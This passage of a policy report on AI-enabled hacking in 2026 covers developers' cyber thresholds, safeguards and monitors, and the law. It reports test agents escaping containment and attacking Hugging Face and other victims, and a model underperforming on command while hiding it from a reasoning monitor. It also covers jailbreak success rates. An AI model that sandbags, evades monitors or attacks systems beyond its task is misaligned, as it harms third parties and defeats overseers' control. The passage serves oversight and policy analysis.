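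The count doesn't capture the November system's method, because that system worked from patches and so used flaws the vendors already knew about. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports broader figures that include such flaws. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed between January and August, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Google attributed the growth to attackers rapidly using high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

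Even these figures mix several effects of AI. The number of flaws disclosed each month doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, which gave attackers many more to choose from. Some of those disclosures came from defenders' use of AI. Greig gives the example of a security company's AI agent that found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups followed within a week. AI contributed to those attacks even if none of the attackers used it.

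### The PHP flaws of October

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used for much of the web, let defenders compare the speed of patching with how quickly working attacks appeared. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) lists them among the flaws that AI had discovered.

| October 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 | Security companies' sensors recorded the first attempts to use the flaws |
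| 20 | Details leaked before the planned announcement |
| 21 | PHP's developers released patches, and mass attempts began soon afterwards |
| Following days | Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared, most of which did not work |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives the earliest date for the attempts, four days before there was a patch, so patching quickly could not have stopped them. They also can't have come from a system like the one Google found, which needs a patch to study. Somebody had either found the flaws independently or heard about them early.

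Once the patches were out, attackers and defenders needed similar amounts of time. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) reports that a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server baited with $2,000 in Bitcoin. Deniz's team secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours, but it already had a list of which server ran which version of PHP and could install updates automatically. An organisation that first had to find its servers would have taken longer, and PHP's developers no longer fully supported the oldest versions. The 19-hour figure comes from one determined researcher, and an unattended AI system might have been faster or might have failed.

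The feared mass break-ins did not happen that month. SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, fairly summarized the situation in late October. By December, Irei was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks doesn't prove that it had, because the response may have prevented them. Site owners had followed official advice to take websites offline until they could install the patch.

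Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that attackers had used the PHP flaws to enter a European government agency and had reached password data within two hours. The layout of the attackers' commands suggested an AI agent. Unit 42 then withdrew its claim about the PHP flaws because it could not confirm how the attackers got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). The retraction did not cover the signs of AI, although a person running a prepared script might leave similar traces.

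### Noisy traces and broken exploits

According to Google's November report, attackers' AI systems also "trade stealth for velocity", as Markovic quotes it, and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. An operator who wanted to stay hidden might have slowed the agent down or told it to skip a risky step. When no operator does this, a well-monitored organisation has a better chance of seeing the attack, though it has less time to react. A small organisation with nobody watching its alarms doesn't get this benefit.

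The broken PHP exploits similarly help and hinder both sides. Most were probably AI-generated, and an attacker who launches one achieves nothing. But defenders can't tell in advance which exploits work, and sorting hundreds of false ones from a few real ones takes time they need for patching, while an attacker's unattended system can try them all.

The attacks may not stay this noisy. Google expects attackers' tools to become stealthier as the models improve, and the Russian group in Anthropic's report had already automated rebuilding its malware until security products stopped detecting it. Attackers can also choose to work slowly. The security company CYFIRMA described a suspected North Korean campaign that searched slowly for vulnerable PHP servers from 21 hijacked machines and abandoned a machine at the first sign of blocking. That campaign may not have used AI, but an unattended AI system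 could work just as slowly, since no operator would be waiting for it to finish.

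## 2026: how developers restrict and monitor hacking by their models

The attack system that Google found in November 2026 needed access keys to several AI models. Attackers who rent a model depend on its supplier, which can refuse their requests and monitor or close their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened these controls in 2026, as their newest models became able to find and exploit flaws that had previously required an expert.

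### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. Each triggers its own precautions, following the if-then logic that developers had adopted earlier.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove obstacles to hacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
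| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, and add safeguards before releasing it or using it widely inside the company | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Models treated as reaching it | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's models approached the High threshold quickly. Their score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes GPT-5.4, released in March, as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level.

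According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some tests can show that a model has not crossed a threshold of ability, but a high score on them does not prove that it has. OpenAI therefore adds expert testing and makes an overall judgement. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its model Astra. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the definition of that level, and it released the model on September 3.

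Only 27 days passed between the warning and the release, although the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest under stricter controls. It can argue that this satisfied the rule, because by then it had specified the safeguards. But OpenAI also wrote that specification and decided that Astra met it, based on an internal report that it published only in summary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had argued that the framework was a weak commitment because it did not say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The release of Astra supports that criticism. Outside firms tested the safeguards, but no outsider had the authority to rule them inadequate.

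The thresholds may not last much longer. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

### How much help the model needs

The Critical threshold depends partly on how much of the work a person has to do. OpenAI therefore ran tests in which security experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model took 29 hours to break out of a widely used web browser and run commands on the host computer. That version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate task, it took Astra less than 12 hours to find a way to gain higher-level permissions on a well-defended operating system.

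Like other fully automated tests, these probably understate what the model could do for a skilled operator, who could suggest where to look and stop it from following dead ends.

The definition has a similar weakness. It requires a model to work "without human intervention", which excludes a model that needs two hints from an expert, even though a state hacking group has experts who can give them. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign stepped in only four to six times per attack. A model that needed as little help against much harder targets might count as High and get weaker safeguards, though a few minutes of human work would hardly make it less dangerous to the victim.

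Astra's rating was cautious, since OpenAI could have argued that the model fell just short of the definition. Irregular, the security company that also supplied the environment for Anthropic's tests, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One browser and one operating system are also fewer than the "many" systems in the definition.

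Later ratings may be harder to trust because models might deliberately do badly in tests. Goemans and colleagues judged that 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI did not find Astra doing this without being told to. Still, developers will need better evidence than low scores and innocent-looking reasoning to show that a future model is below a threshold.

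### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet a Californian law and which sorts models into tiers of ability.

Anthropic has also become more reluctant to promise unilateral restraint. Until February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take from those it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

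Anthropic's screening rules for a particular model are the best guide to what the company considers too dangerous. In July 2026, when Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again worldwide, it published a list of what the model's safeguards should block. Fable 5 should not find software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but it may find those that they can. The limit therefore depends on what those other models can find, not on how much help Fable 5 needs from a person.

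Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it then, attackers would have gained something new and very dangerous. The same answer today would get the lowest severity rating, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure uplift from one model. But Anthropic's limit also rises each time a competitor releases a stronger model, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one.

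The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defined its hacking threshold by uplift. A model reached the threshold if it helped attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. This definition covers both attacks that a person supervises and attacks that run alone, but the company still has to judge how much help is enough. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level below the threshold, but not the threshold itself.

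### What each control acts on

Once a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, its developer can intervene at several points.

| Control | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Refusals | The model's own response to a request |
| Automated screening | Requests and answers, before the user receives the result |
| Provider monitoring and bans | An account's behaviour over time |
| Vetted access | Who may use the riskier abilities |
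| Staged release | When each group of users gets the model |

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get round a refusal with an unusual prompt, known as a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the hacking requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used prompts designed to trick earlier models, which exaggerates the older model's weakness, and neither figure measures how often real attackers succeed.

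Even a 91.5 percent refusal rate would be too low if refusals were the only protection. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why developers also look at the requests that get through and the users who keep trying.

OpenAI screens conversations in two stages. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, picks out anything related to hacking or biology. A slower model then checks this material against OpenAI's rules and blocks answers that are too risky. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also examines the internal activity of the model writing the answer. If a harmful answer seems likely, the system holds back the text until another check finishes.

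OpenAI gave four outside firms detailed feedback on what its safeguards blocked and asked them to find serious jailbreaks. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company says it has since added protections against them. These results are encouraging, but new techniques could still appear after the tests end.

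Developers also lack a common way to rate how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4, based on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could find it. With a shared scale, a company could tell a government whether somebody had obtained one harmless answer or a general-purpose hacking assistant.

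The provider can also act against the account. When an OpenAI account repeatedly tries to build exploits or searches for flaws on a large scale, the company may review the account automatically, and sometimes a person reviews it too. OpenAI can then increase the monitoring, make the model refuse more of the account's requests, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or ban the account. A business that offers OpenAI's models to its own customers can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so OpenAI can act against one attacker without cutting off the other customers.

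### When the model exceeds its instructions

Screening for malicious users would not necessarily stop an agent from attacking something its operator never asked it to attack, as OpenAI's test agents had done in July. OpenAI therefore gave Astra a separate monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the job. In some products, the user can then review what the agent did and decide whether it should continue.

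This gives users an approval step they did not have to build. It helps someone running an authorised test, who may not have noticed that the agent had left the agreed target. It does little to stop a criminal, who can tell the agent to carry on, so OpenAI also needs the misuse screening.

The monitor works alongside the agent and does not hold back every action, so damage can happen before it intervenes. It also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that a similar internal system uses about a fifth as much as the work it monitors.

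OpenAI would prefer models that never trigger the monitor. It built a test from the hardest exercises that its agents had been attempting before they broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of the trials, while Astra did so in none. But OpenAI warns that a model with no failures in a test is not necessarily reliable elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, though the institute did not test whether Astra would succeed.

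### Why legitimate-looking work is hard to screen

Attackers and defenders often need the same help, such as finding flaws in a company's software, which the company wants to fix and a criminal wants to exploit. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the screening should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
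| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The high-risk category is the hardest to handle fairly because it includes the daily work of security professionals. Anthropic acknowledges that whether an activity is a test or a crime depends on who is doing it and with what permission. A classifier that reads the request cannot verify either, and a criminal can easily claim to have permission.

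Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than its earlier models, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. This blocks more attackers but also more defenders. Unless attackers make up a large share of users, even an accurate classifier will mostly interrupt innocent people. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 security requests, 100 come from attackers. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others would stop 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so only about one blocked request in 22 would be malicious.

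Some attacks contain no obviously harmful request. OpenAI's risk models include users who combine permitted steps into a harmful whole across several sessions, accounts or products. Listing a company's public websites, checking whether a particular program has a flaw, and writing a script that logs in to a server are all ordinary work, so a provider that judges each request separately will allow all three. The provider has to connect the requests to see an attack, and Anthropic's slow detection of the 2025 espionage campaign showed how difficult that can be when the work is spread over many accounts.

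Screening more of the conversation at once helps with this, and OpenAI has extended how much its monitors consider for high-risk users. But the company then also examines more of what its customers write, and most of these customers have done nothing wrong. OpenAI has agreed not to keep some business customers' data, which limits how much it can explain afterwards why it stopped a job.

### Vetted access and staged release

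A provider that cannot tell from a request whether the user has permission can check the user beforehand. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, its access programme for security professionals. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals verify their identity. Approved users can get a more permissive setting, Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI continues to monitor them.

According to the published figures, Astra completes far more security tasks for vetted users than for ordinary ones. With standard access, it completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a working exploit to demonstrate a flaw, compared with 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks like those security testers carry out, completion rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. For vetted users, Astra also completed every task in a set that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

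Daybreak Blue does not remove all the limits. Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary advanced hacking. These figures show that the setting allows some kinds of work and still mostly blocks others, but they do not measure how well OpenAI chooses its users. An approved employee could misuse the model, or an attacker could steal the employee's account. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope among its risks, and it requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security.

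Anthropic took a stricter position with Fable 5. It expects to block high-risk work, including penetration testing, until it can better limit such work to people it trusts. OpenAI's approach is more useful to professional testers if its vetting works. Anthropic's approach doesn't rely on vetting, but it turns away legitimate testers.

Staged release gives some groups of users access before others. OpenAI made Astra generally available with its safeguards on, but gave its advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. Anthropic had been more restrictive in April with Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

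The delay is valuable only if defenders use it. A company in the first group can fix its own products, which benefits users who install the fix. A small hospital gains nothing from the delay if no one in the group maintains its old software, and it faces the same attackers when the ability spreads.

### Models on an attacker's own computers

Most of these controls require the model to run on the provider's computers, where the provider passes each request through the screening programs and can cut off access at any time. Users of an open-weight model run their own copy of the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so their requests don't pass through the provider.

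When users run a downloaded model on their own computers, their requests never reach the developer, so it cannot ban accounts or examine patterns of behaviour. Its screening programs run only if the user installs them. The downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but the user can modify the model. The developer can also stage the release only once, because it cannot take back copies after publication.

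Other companies can host an open-weight model and monitor their customers, but an attacker can avoid this monitoring by running the model on bought or rented hardware. The victim's own alarms still work, because they respond to activity on the victim's network, wherever the model runs.

Once attackers can download a model that does the job well enough, refusals by OpenAI's or Anthropic's models won't stop them. Restrictions still matter while the best models are available only through providers, because some attackers will accept being monitored to use them, as the Chinese espionage group apparently did.

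The restrictions may therefore help most in the months before downloadable models catch up. That would make the restrictions worthwhile, but owners of vulnerable systems should use those months to fix their systems.

### Who should get the strongest models?

Supporters of wide access argue that defenders gain more from finding flaws than attackers do, because one fix protects every customer who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Anthropic cites security researchers' long-standing view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws does more good than harm, and notes that the American government has taken the same position.

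The tests of Astra give some support to this view, since OpenAI told the software's developers about the flaws the model found and suggested patches. Restrictions can also hurt defenders directly, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards will cause more friction for defenders than it ultimately wants.

The argument for restriction is that attackers can use a new ability immediately, while many defenders cannot. In the attacks on BeyondTrust software and those by the system that Google found in November, the fix or the news of the flaw helped attackers find victims who had not yet updated. A small firm with no security staff gains little from access to Astra if nobody there would think to ask it for help.

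Astra took 12 hours to turn flaws in an operating system into a working attack. If ordinary users could do that without safeguards, the operating system's developer would have about 12 hours to write a patch and get millions of people to install it before criminals could attack.

Neither side has shown how total harm changes. The flaws that Astra found would have been dangerous if criminals had found them first, but nobody knows how soon that would have happened. Completion and refusal rates also don't measure how many attacks a provider has prevented, since a blocked attacker may give up, switch to another model or do the work by hand.

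The evidence supports restricting some abilities more than others, as both companies do. Help with reading logs, fixing known flaws and installing patches has little value to an attacker, so there is a strong case for giving it to everyone. Working exploits are much more dangerous, and most defenders can patch a flaw without one. Professional testers do need them, which is a good reason to give access to vetted users but not to everyone.

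Finding new flaws is the most difficult case because its effect depends on how quickly the owners of vulnerable systems install patches. More discoveries make them safer if they patch within days, but if they take months, each published discovery gives attackers another way in until they do. Wider access to flaw-finding models therefore needs to come with help for the people who write and install patches, many of whom are volunteers or work for organisations too small to join an early-access programme.

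## 2026: what the law requires and who answers for an attack

AI developers adopted many of their restrictions on hacking voluntarily. Laws in the European Union and California now require the largest developers to plan for dangerous uses of their models and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. These laws regulate how companies manage risk, but responsibility for a particular break-in depends mainly on older rules about hacking, negligence and war, which were written on the assumption that a person would decide to attack.

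### Duties on the largest developers

The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

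Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory to the code's safety chapter must assess. The code's description of this risk covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks much easier for newcomers or make skilled attackers much more damaging. It therefore applies whether or not a person supervises the attack.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack by a model counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign approved each serious step, so a similar campaign might fall outside the definition however much damage it did. A lawyer could argue that two minutes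 of review is not meaningful oversight, but a law about catastrophic risk should not depend on that argument, because the victims suffer the same harm whether or not a person supervised the attack.

| Law | Applies from | Main companies covered | Incident reports and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; outside evaluators, with exceptions |
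| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; no compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Report within 72 hours; no compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

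The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the Illinois audit requirement comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

A short reporting deadline achieves little if the law doesn't count an event as an incident. Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it, if at all, under that exception. The EU code fits the break-in better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model, which the signatory must report within five days.

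Illinois's audits could be the most useful addition, because under the other state laws a developer largely judges its own compliance. An auditor could find out whether a company routinely runs tests without the monitoring it has promised, though an annual audit would probably come too late to stop a problem like OpenAI's, which grew over two months.

None of the four laws requires a person to approve a hacking agent's actions, and criminals would be unlikely to obey such a requirement. The EU code lists the level of human oversight among the things a developer should consider when assessing a model. The AI Act's stronger oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

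The American government's technical guidance is voluntary, although a court may consider it when deciding what a careful company would have done. In January 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, with an appendix on hacking. It advises developers, before releasing a model, to estimate how it could help attackers and to match their safeguards to that risk. In December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, meant for any organisation, which includes advice on resisting attacks that use AI.

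### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

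The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing and "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, all while assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account is good evidence for this, since its staff had traced suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and let it continue.

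The state also alleges that Hugging Face was one of several victims. It lists attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap is troubling, but some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and outsiders can't tell until OpenAI or the court publishes the details.

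OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also argued that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, as Anthropic's incidents show, but that doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

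The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state accuses it of obstruction. According to the state's complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

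Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted a violation for each customer who had read a misleading statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order dictating how it tests models would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

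The case is at its first stage, and the state still has to prove its allegations. If it goes ahead, lawyers will be able to demand internal records and question staff under oath. That evidence could show why OpenAI let the June test continue, a question that METR's agreement with the company excluded.

Other states are also applying pressure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of officials who want more information about the incident. It repeats the mistaken claim that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. Because OpenAI had not released it, laws and safeguards that apply only at release would have done little to prevent the attack.

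### Authorisation and intent

Bonta's claims don't require him to show that anybody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. A criminal prosecutor would find it much harder to avoid proving intent, because the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it.

Authorisation has to come from someone entitled to give it, normally the owner of the system. OpenAI could let its agents attack its own practice targets, but it could not give them permission to enter Hugging Face's servers. The agent that posted "GO" to another agent during the attack could not give that permission either. Similarly, a client's written permission doesn't cover anyone else's computers, so if a penetration tester's agent strays from the client's network into another, whether the tester has committed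 a crime depends on intent.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a company could be liable even if it did not want the damage. One part of the Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Turning off a powerful model's safeguards while leaving it a route to the internet might count as reckless.

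However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional. Cohen and colleagues cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though the program had caused the damage without further direction from him. But Morris had written it to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents, though it did so poorly. The precedent therefore fits OpenAI less well than it fits a criminal whose attack agent does more harm than planned.

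Most lawyers seem to agree that charges against OpenAI or Anthropic are unlikely. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says this is mainly because the Act requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. It also quotes a more cynical suggestion that American prosecutors might be keener if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. In June, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack, but his order could not change what prosecutors have to prove.

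British law has a similar gap. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether it should also be an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. Such an offence would give companies a strong reason to isolate their tests properly. But if Parliament defined it too broadly, it might discourage the tests that show what a model can do.

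### Whose access is it?

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users, and a lower court temporarily barred the agent from the site. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers when the agent browsed the site. They applied the same reasoning to California's computer-access law, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

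The ruling makes it harder for a criminal to blame the AI. If a shopper is responsible for what an agent does on Amazon at their request, someone who sends an agent to steal passwords should be responsible for the theft. The ruling also gives model providers some protection against claims that they hacked their customers' victims. But in OpenAI's tests the provider was also the user, so OpenAI could not say that a customer had given the order.

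The decision has limited scope. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes it as a ruling on the facts presented, which involved customers who knew which site their agent would visit. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and returned the case to the lower court. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place in September.

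### When a person approved some steps, or none

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm advisory, distinguishes three situations: a user tells an agent to hack, a user gives it a vague goal that leads to hacking, or an agent does something nobody could reasonably have expected. Responsibility depends on what the person intended or could foresee, not on how many times they approved the agent's actions.

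Approvals make little difference to the guilt of an attacker's operator. The extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 case seems not to have used them, while the spies in the later campaign kept several, but both intended the intrusions. Whoever set up the system that Google found in November 2026 also intended intrusions if they configured it to attack real websites, whether or not they watched it run. A record of approvals could still help a prosecutor show that an operator knew about a particular theft. Finding the operator and bringing them to court is usually harder than proving guilt.

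Liability is harder to determine when the goal is vague. Suppose a manager tells a capable agent to find out a competitor's prices, and it breaks into the competitor's database. The manager may have wanted only a web search. Alston & Bird suggest that a court might ask whether hacking was a predictable result of giving that job to that agent. If the manager deliberately avoids finding out what the agent did, courts can treat that as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness. Carelessness isn't enough, so a manager who never thought about the agent's methods has a better defence than one who suspected a break-in and told staff not to look.

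The people who run authorised tests fall between the second and third situations. Anthropic's staff believed their test agents had no internet access, so the first break-ins were hard for them to foresee. But OpenAI had had weeks of warning signs. Alston & Bird note that ignored warnings and disabled safeguards could change the legal analysis of an otherwise unexpected attack. Such evidence still might not prove that anyone intended the attack.

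A victim who sues for negligence avoids much of this problem. They would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that this becomes easier as such incidents become more common. California has also passed a law that generally stops defendants from escaping civil liability merely because the AI acted autonomously. This seems right, because the company decides where the agent runs and what it can reach, and the victim has no say in either.

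Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards, and why, because a documented risk assessment can help rebut a charge of recklessness. Such records can also hurt the company, since a plaintiff's lawyer would look early on for a note showing that staff knew about an escape and carried on. The advice is still good, because a person who has to sign a decision may think harder about it.

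### Human judgement in war

International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflicts, so it did not govern the 2025 espionage campaign. In a war, the parties must direct attacks at military targets, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out these precautions, requires them of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people and can't pass the duty to a machine.

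The treaty does not require a person to approve each action. A commander may use an AI agent if they understand its likely effects well enough to make the required judgements. If nobody knows whether the server it will disable also supports a hospital, clicking to approve the action does not give the commander that understanding. Lawyers also disagree about whether an operation that only deletes data or interrupts a service counts as an "attack". If it doesn't, some of the strictest rules do not apply to much of what a hacking agent would do.

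A state is responsible for what its armed forces and intelligence services do, including through AI agents. It is also responsible for what private hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control. It remains responsible even if software makes the final decision, but the victim still has to show which state was behind the attack.

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, adds no approval requirement for hacking. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the January 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". The original 2012 version also excluded such systems. American forces must still obey the law of war and their own orders when they use an AI agent to hack, but the directive doesn't set how closely they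 must supervise it.

### Civilians who launch an agent

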